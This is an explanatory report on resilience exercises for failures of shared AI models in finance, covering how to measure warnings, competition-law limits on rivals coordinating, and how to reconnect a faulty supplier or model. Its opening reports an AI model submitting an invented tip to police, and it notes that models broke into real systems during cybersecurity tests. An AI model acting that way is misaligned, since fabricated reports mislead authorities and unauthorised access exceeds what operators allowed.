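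Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases without naming the organisations. The company notified each US government agency involved and briefed the White House. It says it withheld the names to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems and because they had asked not to be named. These are good reasons for leaving out names, but an unattributed warning under TLP:GREEN could still have alerted other police forces that an AI model had submitted an invented tip through a public form, and given the date, so that they could check their own records.

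Open disclosure has sometimes prompted another company to act quickly. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agent had broken into real systems, Anthropic checked more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, it announced that several of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The false tip came from a different kind of test twelve days before Anthropic's announcement and did not reach the police for another ten weeks.

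### How an exercise can measure sharing

In a real incident, investigators may argue for months about who could have known what, and when. Exercise organisers know when the fault began and whom it affects, so they can measure how well participants share information. Published after-action reports contain few such figures. One exception is the 2018 British finding that firms took less than an hour to agree on what to tell the public.

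The time to first warning is more useful if organisers split it into the time taken to notice the problem and the time taken to tell another organisation. Suppose Bank C receives Tuesday's figures at six that evening, its analyst notices the rise at ten on Wednesday morning, and the bank first calls another organisation at four on Thursday afternoon. The bank took 16 hours to notice and another 30 to tell anyone outside. Better monitoring could save at most the 16 hours, because the other 30 depend on permission and contact lists. The same split would be useful for Philadelphia's 81 days, since a developer that doesn't read its logs needs a different remedy from one that waits for its lawyers.

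Organisers should look at which affected firms a warning missed, as well as the share it reached. Seven organisations in the Monday scenario run the new version: Banks A to E, the clearing house and the grid operator. A warning through the financial ISAC could reach six of them, or 86%, but miss the grid operator, which would keep reading old outage notices. A firm should count as reached only when somebody who can act on the warning has confirmed reading it, since an email may go to an inbox that nobody checks.

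Firms could improve both measures by warning everyone about everything, so organisers also need to count false alarms. Each of the six banks receives a daily figure for each of 20 systems. Suppose each figure rises by a quarter by chance on one day in ten. If the banks sent a warning about every rise like this, they would send about 12 false warnings a day (6 × 20 × 0.1), and people would soon stop reading them.

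The banks could instead pool their figures and issue a warning only when at least four of them saw the same system rise. If the rises were independent, the expected number of false warnings per day would be

20 × (C(6, 4) × 0.1^4 × 0.9^2 + C(6, 5) × 0.1^5 × 0.9 + 0.1^6) ≈ 0.025

or about one every 39 days. This rule would still catch the Monday fault, which raises held payments at four banks. It would miss a fault that affected only three, and paydays would cause more false alarms than the formula predicts. The banks would also need somebody to hold the pooled figures, such as the ISAC or the regulator.

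Organisers can measure the accuracy of the common picture by pausing the exercise for two minutes at noon and asking all nine participants the same five questions. They might ask which version is at fault, who else is affected, whether this is an attack, what the provider is doing and whether the old version is safe. The organisers then compare the 45 answers with their private record of what is happening. If 27 are right, the score is 60%. A participant who answers "don't know" should lose fewer points than one who is confidently wrong, because the first will keep asking.

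Organisers need to score agreement between participants separately from accuracy, because participants may all believe the same false story. If organisers repeat the questions half an hour after the anonymous post falsely claims responsibility, and nine participants now agree that they are under attack, agreement has increased even though the answers have become less accurate.

Participants who know the organisers are timing them may also send a quick but useless message, such as "we are seeing issues with a supplier". The organisers should therefore stop the clock only at the first warning that another firm could act on, which must name at least the model, the version and the symptom.

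## What competition law allows rivals to discuss and do

When the analyst at Bank C asks a lawyer for permission to ring Bank F, the lawyer has to consider competition law because the two banks are rivals. A bank may plan for a crisis alone, but planning with rivals raises a legal difficulty because competition depends partly on rivals not knowing what the others will do.

Suppose two banks each have 1,000 customers who pay £10 for an urgent payment. If only one bank cuts its price to £9, it attracts 300 of the other's customers and takes £11,700, while the other takes £7,000. If both cut, each takes £9,000. A bank that doesn't know its rival's plans therefore does better by cutting, whatever the rival does. But if each knows that the other would match a cut at once, neither gains by cutting, and customers go on paying £10. The banks can reach this outcome just by revealing their plans, without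 promising each other anything.

Rivals that exchange information still make their own decisions, though with less uncertainty about each other. Joint action replaces those separate decisions with a common one and is usually harder to defend under competition law. An exercise about a faulty AI model can move from exchanging information to acting jointly in minutes, for example if four banks compare their held payments and someone then suggests that they all switch the model off at noon.

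### The legal test

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how courts apply it. A court first decides whether there was an agreement. If six banks each switch off a faulty model for their own reasons, they haven't made one, even if they all do it in the same minute. The court then considers the effect on competition. A few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. Courts judge most others, including most exchanges of information, under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

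Safety is a weaker justification for restricting competition than it may seem. In a 1978 case, a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Banks defending a joint measure should therefore explain how it keeps the market working, for instance by getting payments to rival banks on time, rather than argue that competition is dangerous.

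The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It also covers "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement, so rivals can break the rule just by revealing their plans. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting could be enough. Firms can justify a restriction if it brings economic or technical progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction goes no further than necessary, and substantial competition remains.

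British law has nearly the same rule and exception, in the Competition Act 1998. The FCA, which takes part in SIMEX, can enforce the Act against financial firms. Ministers can suspend the rule by order for exceptional reasons of public policy, as they did in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. A British exercise could test how quickly banks would get such an order.

### The American texts and their current status

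In April 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US competition law, issued a joint statement on cybersecurity. They had found that firms were reluctant to warn rivals about threats because their lawyers had advised against it. The agencies said competition law was not a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing, mainly because threat data is highly technical and very different from current or future prices and output, according to Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*. Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014) points out that firms still need safeguards to limit what else they reveal.

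Neither agency appears to have withdrawn the statement, but it describes only how the two federal agencies intend to enforce the law. It doesn't protect firms from private lawsuits or state-law claims, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts rivals from competition law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other against a threat, for a cybersecurity purpose. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. Like the Act's other protections, it probably doesn't cover a supplier's honest mistake either. If the Act expires on 11 December, earlier exchanges will stay protected, but firms will have to rely on the 2014 statement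 and the ordinary test for new ones.

The agencies have withdrawn older and more general guidance. In 2023 they dropped policy statements on health care that firms in other industries had used as a guide to exchanging information safely. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to the law firm Pillsbury, those guidelines had included "antitrust safety zones" to make enforcement more predictable. The agencies argued that the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had developed (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

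The withdrawal left lawyers with less to cite when they approve a collaboration, though it didn't make any collaboration illegal. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether they should write new guidance and what it should cover, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The FTC named information and data sharing among the possible topics. The agencies do not appear to have published a replacement yet.

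The newest text is a U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July. It would create two exemptions for AI. Organisations could exchange information and assistance about certain serious AI risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release or use of AI to reduce those risks, if they first sent the Justice Department written notice. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress does not appear to have enacted any such exemption.

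### Five cases from an AI exercise

We can apply these rules to the Monday scenario, in which six banks rent the same fraud model. The answers below are interpretations of mainly American law, and a bank's own lawyers might disagree.

#### Sharing a technical fault signature

A fault signature is a description that lets another firm recognise the same fault, such as "the new version misreads a date next to a long contract number". The competition-law risk of sharing one is low because it contains nothing about what a bank charges or plans to sell.

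The examples that Bank C attaches could affect whether competition law allows it to share them. Ten real payments would show a rival who some of Bank C's business customers are and how much they spend. Invented payments that trigger the same fault would avoid this problem.

Once the provider has admitted its mistake, Bank C can no longer count on the 2015 exemption. It would rely on the rule of reason, and the agencies' 2014 reasoning about technical data would still be a good argument. The 2026 bill covers AI that disrupts critical infrastructure even without an attacker, but only if the disruption is likely to significantly affect security or public health or safety. The grid operator's misfiled outage notices might meet that condition, but the banks' late payments probably wouldn't.

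#### Sharing outage times

The banks can safely tell each other when the model stopped working, since that is a fact about the past and about a supplier. Sharing when each expects to resume a service is riskier. If Bank A learns privately that its main rival can't take on business customers until Thursday, Bank A has less reason to offer those customers a good price before then. The risk is much lower if the rival tells its customers and the public at the same time as it tells Bank A.

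Outage times are much more sensitive in the electricity market. Suppose three rival power stations can each produce 500 megawatts and customers need 900. Any two stations are enough, so each owner has to keep its price low or risk selling nothing. If one station is out, the market needs both of the others, and an owner who knows this can ask a far higher price. The grid operator has to know about the outage, but a rival generator doesn't need a private warning. EU energy law deals with this by requiring firms to publish such outages to the whole market.

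The 2015 Act would be relevant if the outage times helped banks recognise or stop an attack. It would not protect an exchange of plans for winning customers while a rival was unavailable.

#### Comparing a provider's contract terms

Banks compete both for customers and as buyers of AI. If they tell each other what they pay the provider, they may all start to insist on the same price. They also learn about one another's costs, which makes it easier to predict one another's prices. The sharing exemptions in the 2015 Act and the 2026 bill don't cover exchanges of price and cost information, so a bank would have to defend such an exchange under the ordinary test.

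The organisers of an exercise rarely need to know the prices, but they do need to know whether the provider must warn customers before an update and which customers it will help first in an outage. Comparing those terms is less risky than comparing prices, though each bank should check that its contract lets it disclose them. The safest method is for a regulator or another neutral body to read all six contracts and report, for example, that only two of them require a day's notice of updates. If the banks then want to negotiate better terms together, they need separate legal advice before they start.

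#### Agreeing that all will drop a provider

A group boycott is an agreement between rivals not to deal with somebody. If the banks agreed to suspend the provider, that could count as one, and the provider could lose most of its income in an afternoon. American courts have generally condemned boycotts automatically only when powerful firms boycott suppliers or customers to stop them dealing with a competitor. A short suspension for safety would therefore probably be judged under the rule of reason. The banks' case would be stronger if they suspended only the faulty version until it passed a test, and much weaker if they all moved permanently to another provider that some of them partly owned.

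The cautious course is for the banks to share the evidence and decide separately. But they may decide at different times, and the 2018 British exercise showed how differently firms judge when to suspend a service. A regulator can solve this by ordering all six to stop. Felstead argues, about a possible statute for AI developers, that obeying a binding legal requirement is not a conspiracy, and the same reasoning applies to an order to the banks. An official's informal suggestion would protect the banks much less.

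The 2015 exemption excludes boycotts, and so does the first part of the 2026 bill, which covers information sharing. The exclusion doesn't apply to the bill's second part, which covers agreements to limit the "use" of AI, so the six banks could argue that this part permits a joint suspension if the danger were serious enough to qualify. They would have to notify the Justice Department first, but the bill sets no waiting period, so notice given five minutes beforehand would apparently be enough.

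#### Agreeing to delay deployment of a model

Rival developers that agree not to release a model are limiting output, which courts ordinarily treat as illegal per se. Felstead shows that the legal risk depends on how the delay is designed, using a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and greatest if the developers make a formal agreement. The risk is in between if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, because one developer's failed test still stops another's work.

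Commitments, checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause effective, but they would also help a plaintiff show that the developers had an agreement. The bill's second exemption is meant for this case. An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives joint research some protection but expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

Banks could also agree among themselves to wait a week before installing any new version. This carries less legal risk than a pact between developers, since the banks buy the model rather than sell it, but it would still be a joint decision about what to buy and when. It would also be bad engineering, because if all six banks waited a week, as Bank F does, they would all install the faulty version on the same day, leaving no bank to compare with. Having each bank set its own schedule is both legally safer and better for the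 sector here.

### The usual safeguards

Organisers can keep most exercises well away from trouble with a few ordinary precautions.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A competition lawyer attends | A discussion that drifts from faults to prices | The lawyer doesn't hear the conversation at lunch |
| A fixed agenda | Talk that has nothing to do with the incident | A realistic crisis produces questions that nobody planned for |
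| Invented company names | Disclosures about a real supplier or rival | Participants recognise the only provider that fits the description |
| Anonymised totals | Firms learning one another's figures | The group is too small |
| A neutral organiser | Rivals sending sensitive data directly to each other | The organiser's report reveals too much |
| Each firm decides alone | An agreement on joint action | Participants announce their decisions in turn and then copy one another |

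SIFMA gave invented names to the supplier in its 2023 exercise (Mammoth) and the clearing house in its 2025 exercise (ACME). This let participants discuss dropping a provider without threatening a real one. An AI exercise could do the same, though the developer would be harder to disguise if only three or four companies make suitable models.

Anonymised totals hide each firm's figures only if the group is large enough. Suppose three banks learn that they pay a provider £100,000 a year on average. Bank A pays £90,000, so it knows the other two pay £210,000 between them. If it has also heard that Bank B pays £100,000, it can work out that Bank C pays £110,000. The health care statements that the agencies withdrew in 2023 offered a more cautious standard, under which a third party collected the data, the data was more than three months old, each figure drew on at least five firms, and no firm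 accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. Organisers can still use this as a rule of thumb for prices, although it no longer offers any official assurance. It would be useless for sharing data on held payments during an incident, because three-month-old figures can't reveal a current fault.

PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays* quotes a lawyer's advice to define a collaboration's purpose at the start, tie each restriction to that purpose, and regularly check whether the restrictions are outdated. After an exercise, for example, the organisers could check that a temporary rule about sharing evidence hasn't become a standing arrangement about which suppliers to use.

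The requirement that each firm decide alone is the safeguard most likely to conflict with an exercise's purpose, because firms' separate decisions have clashed in many exercises. As a compromise, a regulator could consult the banks and then publish criteria for suspending a service, so that the banks don't have to agree on them among themselves. Each bank could then apply the criteria to its own model without making commitments to the others.

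### Has an exercise ever led to a case?

No known enforcement case has arisen from a sector exercise in the United States, the EU or Britain. This is mildly reassuring, since some of these exercises have run for more than a decade, but it is weak evidence about the harder AI cases. Past exercises mostly concerned attacks and outages, often with authorities taking part, and no public exercise is known to have ended with an agreement to boycott a supplier or delay a product.

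The closest recent lawsuit does not concern exercises. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of their AI models. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents and relies on public statements and press reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later OpenAI's Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day a colleague of his confirmed that talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

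The plaintiffs present this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. They are claiming three times their losses, which American law allows in such cases. They say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). On 3 October the suit was at an early stage and the court had not yet certified a class (Levine, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, 2026). It is therefore not evidence that the companies broke the law, but it shows that developers can be sued within days of confirming that they are cooperating.

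### Do AI developers need an exemption?

Supporters of an exemption argue that fear of the law prevents useful cooperation, including cooperation that courts would allow. The International Center for Law & Economics told the two agencies that this harm is hard to see because it consists of projects that never start. The most specific example, reported in Just Security, is testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers. He said competition law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

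This is evidence of caution, but it comes from an interested party. Developers also keep secrets from one another for commercial reasons, and a lawyer's warning gives them a convenient excuse. The *Just Security* article acknowledges that rivalry may limit cooperation too, and it discloses that its writers' organisation had drafted its own proposal and supports the bill. A weaker example, also often cited, is that OpenAI and Anthropic used only publicly released models when they tested each other's systems in 2025. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit, but does not show that it does.

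Many opponents of an antitrust exemption for AI companies think the companies want protection from competition more than they want safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration has since called the companies' bid "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

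Some object that existing law already leaves enough room for cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have several lawful ways to work together on safety. Most of the competition experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber doesn't give the number of experts, so the report is useful for its arguments but only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

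The bill includes safeguards meant to address the fear of cartels. A company that relied on an exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any part of its conduct with another purpose was insubstantial. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI risks overall. But the department would have to keep notices of planned delays confidential. Customers might never learn that rivals had agreed to hold back a product, so catching abuses would depend largely on how carefully the department read the notices.

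The case for exempting joint delays is stronger than the case for exempting information sharing. Official guidance can't stop a private lawsuit like the one in California, and a court might condemn a delay without considering the reasons for it. Few people dispute that rivals may exchange technical facts about a fault, so clear guidance would probably be enough for most of what a sector exercise involves.

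Without waiting for new guidance, a firm can ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which the department says how it would view a planned activity. *Just Security* objects that these reviews often take months, which is far too slow once a model has failed. But exercises are scheduled in advance, so organisers could submit their rules for sharing information a year ahead and ask for the review to cover using them in a real incident too.

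## Disconnecting and reconnecting a failed supplier or model

A firm that cuts off a failed supplier may protect itself but leave other firms short of money. Suppose hackers have planted malware in a company that processes payments for several banks. If Bank A cuts its link to the company, the malware can't reach it, but Bank B doesn't receive money it was counting on and may hold back its own payments. If Bank A keeps the link open, the money arrives, but the malware may spread to Bank A and then to the firms connected to it.

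Firms can often cut only part of their connection to a supplier. SIFMA's *Financial Services Sector Reconnection Framework* (2025) describes three ways to do this. A firm can switch off the systems that exchange data with the supplier, remove the supplier's access rights, or stop sending or accepting traffic. Bank A could refuse incoming files, which might carry malware, and still send its payments. That would be sensible only if Bank A trusted the supplier to process the payments correctly and keep the data safe.

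### From suspicion to a cleared backlog

The steps below apply to a hacked supplier and, with some changes, to a faulty model. They often overlap in practice.

| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | If firms differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | The team that runs the service | Odd figures, complaints, a warning from the supplier | One bank relies on output that another no longer trusts |
| Isolation | Security staff in an emergency, otherwise the head of the affected business | Signs of continuing harm, weighed against the payments that will stop | Banks that stay connected may not receive money from those that cut the link |
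| Fallback | The head of the affected business | The last test of the fallback, and the staff available | Several banks may overload the same alternative |
| Investigation | The supplier, while customers check their own systems | Logs, version records, examples of errors | The supplier has to choose whose symptoms to examine first |
| Proof of safety | A senior officer of the supplier signs, and each customer judges | The cause, the repair, test results, unresolved faults | One bank accepts the signature and another wants its own tests |
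| Staged reconnection | The head of the affected business | Small test transactions, then closely watched real ones | Counterparties may not know who is back |
| Clearing the backlog | The head of operations, after consulting regulators on priorities | Deadlines, amounts, harm to customers | Two banks may each wait for the other to pay first |

SIFMA lets security staff cut a link in an emergency but leaves reconnection to the managers responsible for the business. This is sensible, because malware can spread while managers arrange a meeting. But security staff may not know which payments they are stopping, so a manager should review the cut within an hour or so.

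Each firm decides for itself whether to disconnect, and the 2018 British exercise showed that these decisions can differ widely. Firms that agree to disconnect together risk breaching competition law, because the agreement could count as a joint refusal to deal. They can still tell their counterparties which links they have closed and which payments will be late as a result.

### The evidence that a supplier has to provide

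SIFMA's framework dates from 2020. The Analysis and Resilience Center, an industry body, led several exercises that tested the protocol behind it, according to an earlier version of the framework, *Reconnection Framework for Remediating Cyber Events* (2024). CMORG, the British resilience group, based its own framework on SIFMA's, and the two are now closely aligned.

The framework has five phases: assess, remediate, assure, reconnect and recover. The supplier first tells its customers what happened and how it affects them. It removes the intruder, restores its systems from sources it trusts, and checks that they work. Then it provides an attestation, a signed statement that, to the best of its knowledge, it is ready to resume normal operations. The statement can include test results and should disclose anything still unrepaired.

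An officer accountable for security or operations should sign the supplier's attestation and know enough to discuss every detail. The supplier can also have an outside investigation firm attest. The firm's full forensic report usually takes longer, and SIFMA advises customers to consider deciding whether to reconnect without waiting for it.

Many customers will also want to question the supplier directly. If an AI provider has 200 disconnected customers that each want a 45-minute call, and only six engineers who can answer their questions, each engineer faces 25 hours of calls. A sector-wide call can answer the common questions first, though SIFMA warns that it doesn't replace direct contact.

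The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026) draws on the American and British work and sets no regulatory expectations. It adds an option that lets a supplier attest that it is ready for a "degraded but safe" service. An AI provider could use this option to bring back a model that gives advice but can't yet block payments.

#### DTCC's stricter terms

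DTCC, which runs the main American clearing and settlement systems, can disconnect its members. It proposed new rules for this in March 2025, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Fixed Income Clearing Corporation; Notice of Filing* (2025). The SEC approved an amended version that November, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Greenlights Fixes for Wall Street System Glitches and Outages* (2025).

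Before DTCC reconnects a member, it requires:

- a report from an outside cybersecurity firm, or a summary of it, which explains the cause and confirms at least 72 hours of normal operation
- an attestation from a director or senior manager that the report is accurate and the urgent recommendations are in place
- an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain losses.

The member must also show that it can resubmit old messages and reverse them. Two of DTCC's most senior executives decide whether to disconnect a member, and two must approve reconnection. Previously one executive could order a disconnection alone, but a management committee and the board had to review it within five business days. The new rules replace that review with prompt notice to the board, the rest of the committee and the SEC. A disconnected member still has to meet its obligations to DTCC, so it needs another way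 to send instructions.

In a letter to the SEC, SIFMA (2025) objected to parts of the original proposal. It argued that disconnection was a response to lost trust after an attack, and that applying it to ordinary faults could spread disruption. It saw no need for a cybersecurity firm's report when the cause was, for example, a badly managed software change. It also wanted DTCC to commit explicitly to weighing the cyber risk against the effect on business.

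DTCC narrowed its definition of a disruption in June, but the definition still covers malfunctions of systems connected to its own (SEC, 2025). A bank whose AI system sent DTCC corrupted instructions could therefore be disconnected even if there had been no attack. SIFMA is right that a search for intruders would add little in that case. But a bank or clearing house can also lose trust in a model that nobody has attacked, and it then needs evidence that such a search can't provide.

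### What a bank can do with a faulty model

Restricting a model's permissions is often the quickest response. A fraud model could keep flagging suspicious payments but no longer be able to hold them. Bank E always uses the model this way in the Monday scenario. The restriction helps if the model holds too many legitimate payments, but not if it has started to miss fraud.

Returning to an earlier version may repair the fault if the supplier has kept that version, though it wouldn't fix Bank B's system in the Monday scenario. Switching to another provider avoids the faulty model, but the bank needs to have already tested the replacement and reserved capacity. People can handle unfamiliar cases, but they usually process far fewer cases than the model. Switching the model off stops its errors at once, but the bank then has to use one of these alternatives or suspend the service.

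Anthropic received an American export order at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon in June 2026, and its customers had to find a fallback quickly. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, not only foreign ones, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Customers could go back to its other models, which stayed available. Buying the disabled models through a cloud company did not protect customers. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that, according to Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

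The customers couldn't decide when to reconnect, either. According to Fortune (2026), access returned only after the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks and relaxed its controls. The government was concerned about national security, so its approval gave a bank no evidence of how well the model would do the bank's work. A bank would have been wise to test the model again, in case the safeguard Anthropic had added blocked some of the bank's ordinary requests.

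### Why clean systems don't prove that a model works

In the Monday scenario, a forensic investigator could confirm that nobody had broken into the provider and that the installed model was the one its engineers had approved, but the model would still misread dates. Ordinary software can also have bugs without a break-in, but engineers can often find the faulty line of code and show that they have changed it. With a model, they may only be able to show that the errors have stopped in the cases they tested.

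An agreed test set of past cases with known right answers would give banks more relevant evidence. If a model handles 300 randomly chosen payments without an error, a bank can be about 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

A random test can easily miss a rare fault, though. If the layout that confuses the model appears in one payment in 500, there is a 55% chance that none of the 300 test payments contains it (0.998^300 ≈ 0.55). The banks should therefore add examples of every fault they know about. They could ask a neutral body to keep some cases secret, so that the provider can't adjust the model to pass them. Each bank also needs cases that test its own setup.

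Banks can also run the restored model beside the old process for a while. The model makes decisions that the bank doesn't act on, and staff examine the cases where it disagrees with the reviewers or the old filter. Reviewers' mistakes will cause some of the disagreements. The payments that people decide by hand during an outage provide recent cases for this comparison at no extra cost.

Limiting volume reduces the damage from errors that the tests miss. A bank might give the model a tenth of its payments on the first day and raise the share only if the results are good. SIFMA recommends starting with low-value transactions that cover the normal range of data. The range matters here because the Monday fault affects energy contracts, so a few small payments between household accounts would all go through correctly without revealing it.

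These suggestions adapt the frameworks' test transactions and phased restarts, which were designed for hacked systems. No publicly reported sector-wide exercise appears to have tried them on a shared model, so nobody knows how much evidence rival banks would accept from one another or how long they would take to agree on a test set.

### Three days offline and two weeks to catch up

In this invented example, a bank's AI system normally checks 10,000 payments a day. When the bank switches it off, reviewers can check only 500 a day, so the backlog grows by 9,500 a day and reaches 28,500 after three days.

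The system then restarts at 120% of normal capacity and the reviewers return to their other work. It can check 12,000 payments a day, but 10,000 new ones keep arriving, so the backlog shrinks by only 2,000 a day. The time to clear it is

3 × (1 − 0.05) ÷ (1.20 − 1) = 14.25 days

Each extra day before the restart adds 9,500 payments to the backlog and 4.75 days to the time it takes to clear. If the bank waited another 72 hours to see the system run normally in a test environment, the backlog would double to 57,000 payments and take 28.5 days to clear. A bank that copied DTCC's 72-hour rule would face this delay, although the rule doesn't apply to a bank's AI supplier.

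| Plan | Backlog at full restart | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Full restart after three days, at 120% | 28,500 | 14.25 |
| Another 72 hours of proof, then 120% | 57,000 | 28.5 |
| Two days of staged restart, then 120% | 40,000 | 20 |
| Full restart after three days, at 150% | 28,500 | 5.7 |
| Simple rules release 70% of payments during the outage, then 120% | 7,500 | 3.75 |

In the staged plan, the model handles a quarter of normal volume on the first day and half on the second, while the reviewers continue working. The simple rules in the last plan might release small payments to people the customer has paid before. Some fraud would get through, but the bank would avoid most of the backlog. Extra capacity also helps a great deal, though a provider may not have enough for every customer at once.

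The bank also has to decide which queued payments to process first. If it starts with the oldest, a payment that arrives just after the full restart on the fourth day waits about 2.4 days (28,500 ÷ 12,000), even though the model is working again. If it starts with the newest, the oldest may wait for two weeks. Sorting by deadline and by harm to customers is probably better than either, but someone has to do it. Customers may also have resent urgent payments by another route, so the bank needs to remove duplicates before it releases the queue.

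### What to rehearse and what to time

In the Quantum Dawn VIII exercise, DTCC cut off a fictional clearing house. SIFMA's report on the exercise recommends "reconnection sprints". An AI version could begin when the provider announces that it has repaired the model. This would leave time for decisions that participants in a one-day exercise usually reach late in the afternoon, if at all.

The provider's head of operations might sign a statement that the fault is gone. Bank A then finds two errors in 300 test payments, while Bank D finds none. Each bank has to decide whether to reconnect, how many payments to allow and whether to share its results with the other. An hour after Bank D restarts, the organisers could make the fault reappear in a small share of its payments. Bank D would need to know who can stop the model again and which of the past hour's decisions its staff have to check.

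Observers should time three intervals: from the first doubt to a decision to disconnect by someone with the authority to make it, from that decision to when the last link is closed, and from the shutdown to the first payment through the fallback. After the repair, they should record when the first and last banks reconnect, and ask the late ones what evidence they were waiting for.

A short exercise can't run long enough to clear a backlog, but the organisers can calculate how long clearing it would take. They need each bank's normal payment volume, its capacity during the outage and its capacity after the restart. They can then compare the result with what the bank's spokesperson has just told customers about when their payments will arrive.

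## Whether exercises improve the response to real failures

Exercises have exposed many weaknesses, but that doesn't prove they make real failures less harmful. A sector could rehearse every two years, find weaknesses each time, and still respond no better when a supplier fails. The case for exercises depends on four separate claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
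|---|---|---|
| Exercises find unknown weaknesses | Findings that were missing from a list of known weaknesses written beforehand | Many findings, though it is often unclear who already knew |
| Organisations fix the weaknesses | A successful retest | Organisers' statements, and some findings that recur |
| People respond better afterwards | Measured performance in a real incident, with a comparison group | Health studies, mostly of what participants think |
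| Fewer services fail | Many years of outage records for firms that did and did not take part | Nothing convincing |

### From finding a weakness to fixing it

Exercises clearly find weaknesses, such as the missing access passes in Quantum Dawn VIII, but it is less clear how often nobody knew about them beforehand. A telecoms engineer, for example, may have been warning about a single cable route for years. An exercise that gets the chief executive's attention is useful, but a good internal report might have done the same for much less money. Organisers could check how many of the weaknesses were new by asking each firm to list the ones it knows about before the exercise starts.

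Some faults seem to show up only in a realistic rehearsal. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which practice under pressure revealed errors that discussions and normal work had missed. This is a reason to pay for a live test of a model's fallback, although the research was about emergency response.

Most of the public evidence that British financial firms fix the problems found in exercises comes from the organisers' own statements. In September 2019 the Bank of England said its 2018 exercise had shown that the sector had carried out the recommendations from the previous one, according to Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019). The firms' quick agreement on public statements in 2018 is consistent with this. But the Bank co-chairs the group that commissioned the exercise, and outsiders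 can't check such a general claim without knowing what the recommendations were and when each firm completed them.

Other fixes, such as the American directory of crisis contacts, have stalled. Health organisations also have trouble carrying out fixes. The same lessons recur after both exercises and real emergencies, which Skryabina and colleagues take as a sign that organisations often fail to act on them.

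### What health researchers have measured

Most research on whether exercises work comes from health care and disaster response. It includes enough work on disaster simulations for a review, *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023). *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses a search of four databases to examine how to improve public health exercises, rather than whether they work.

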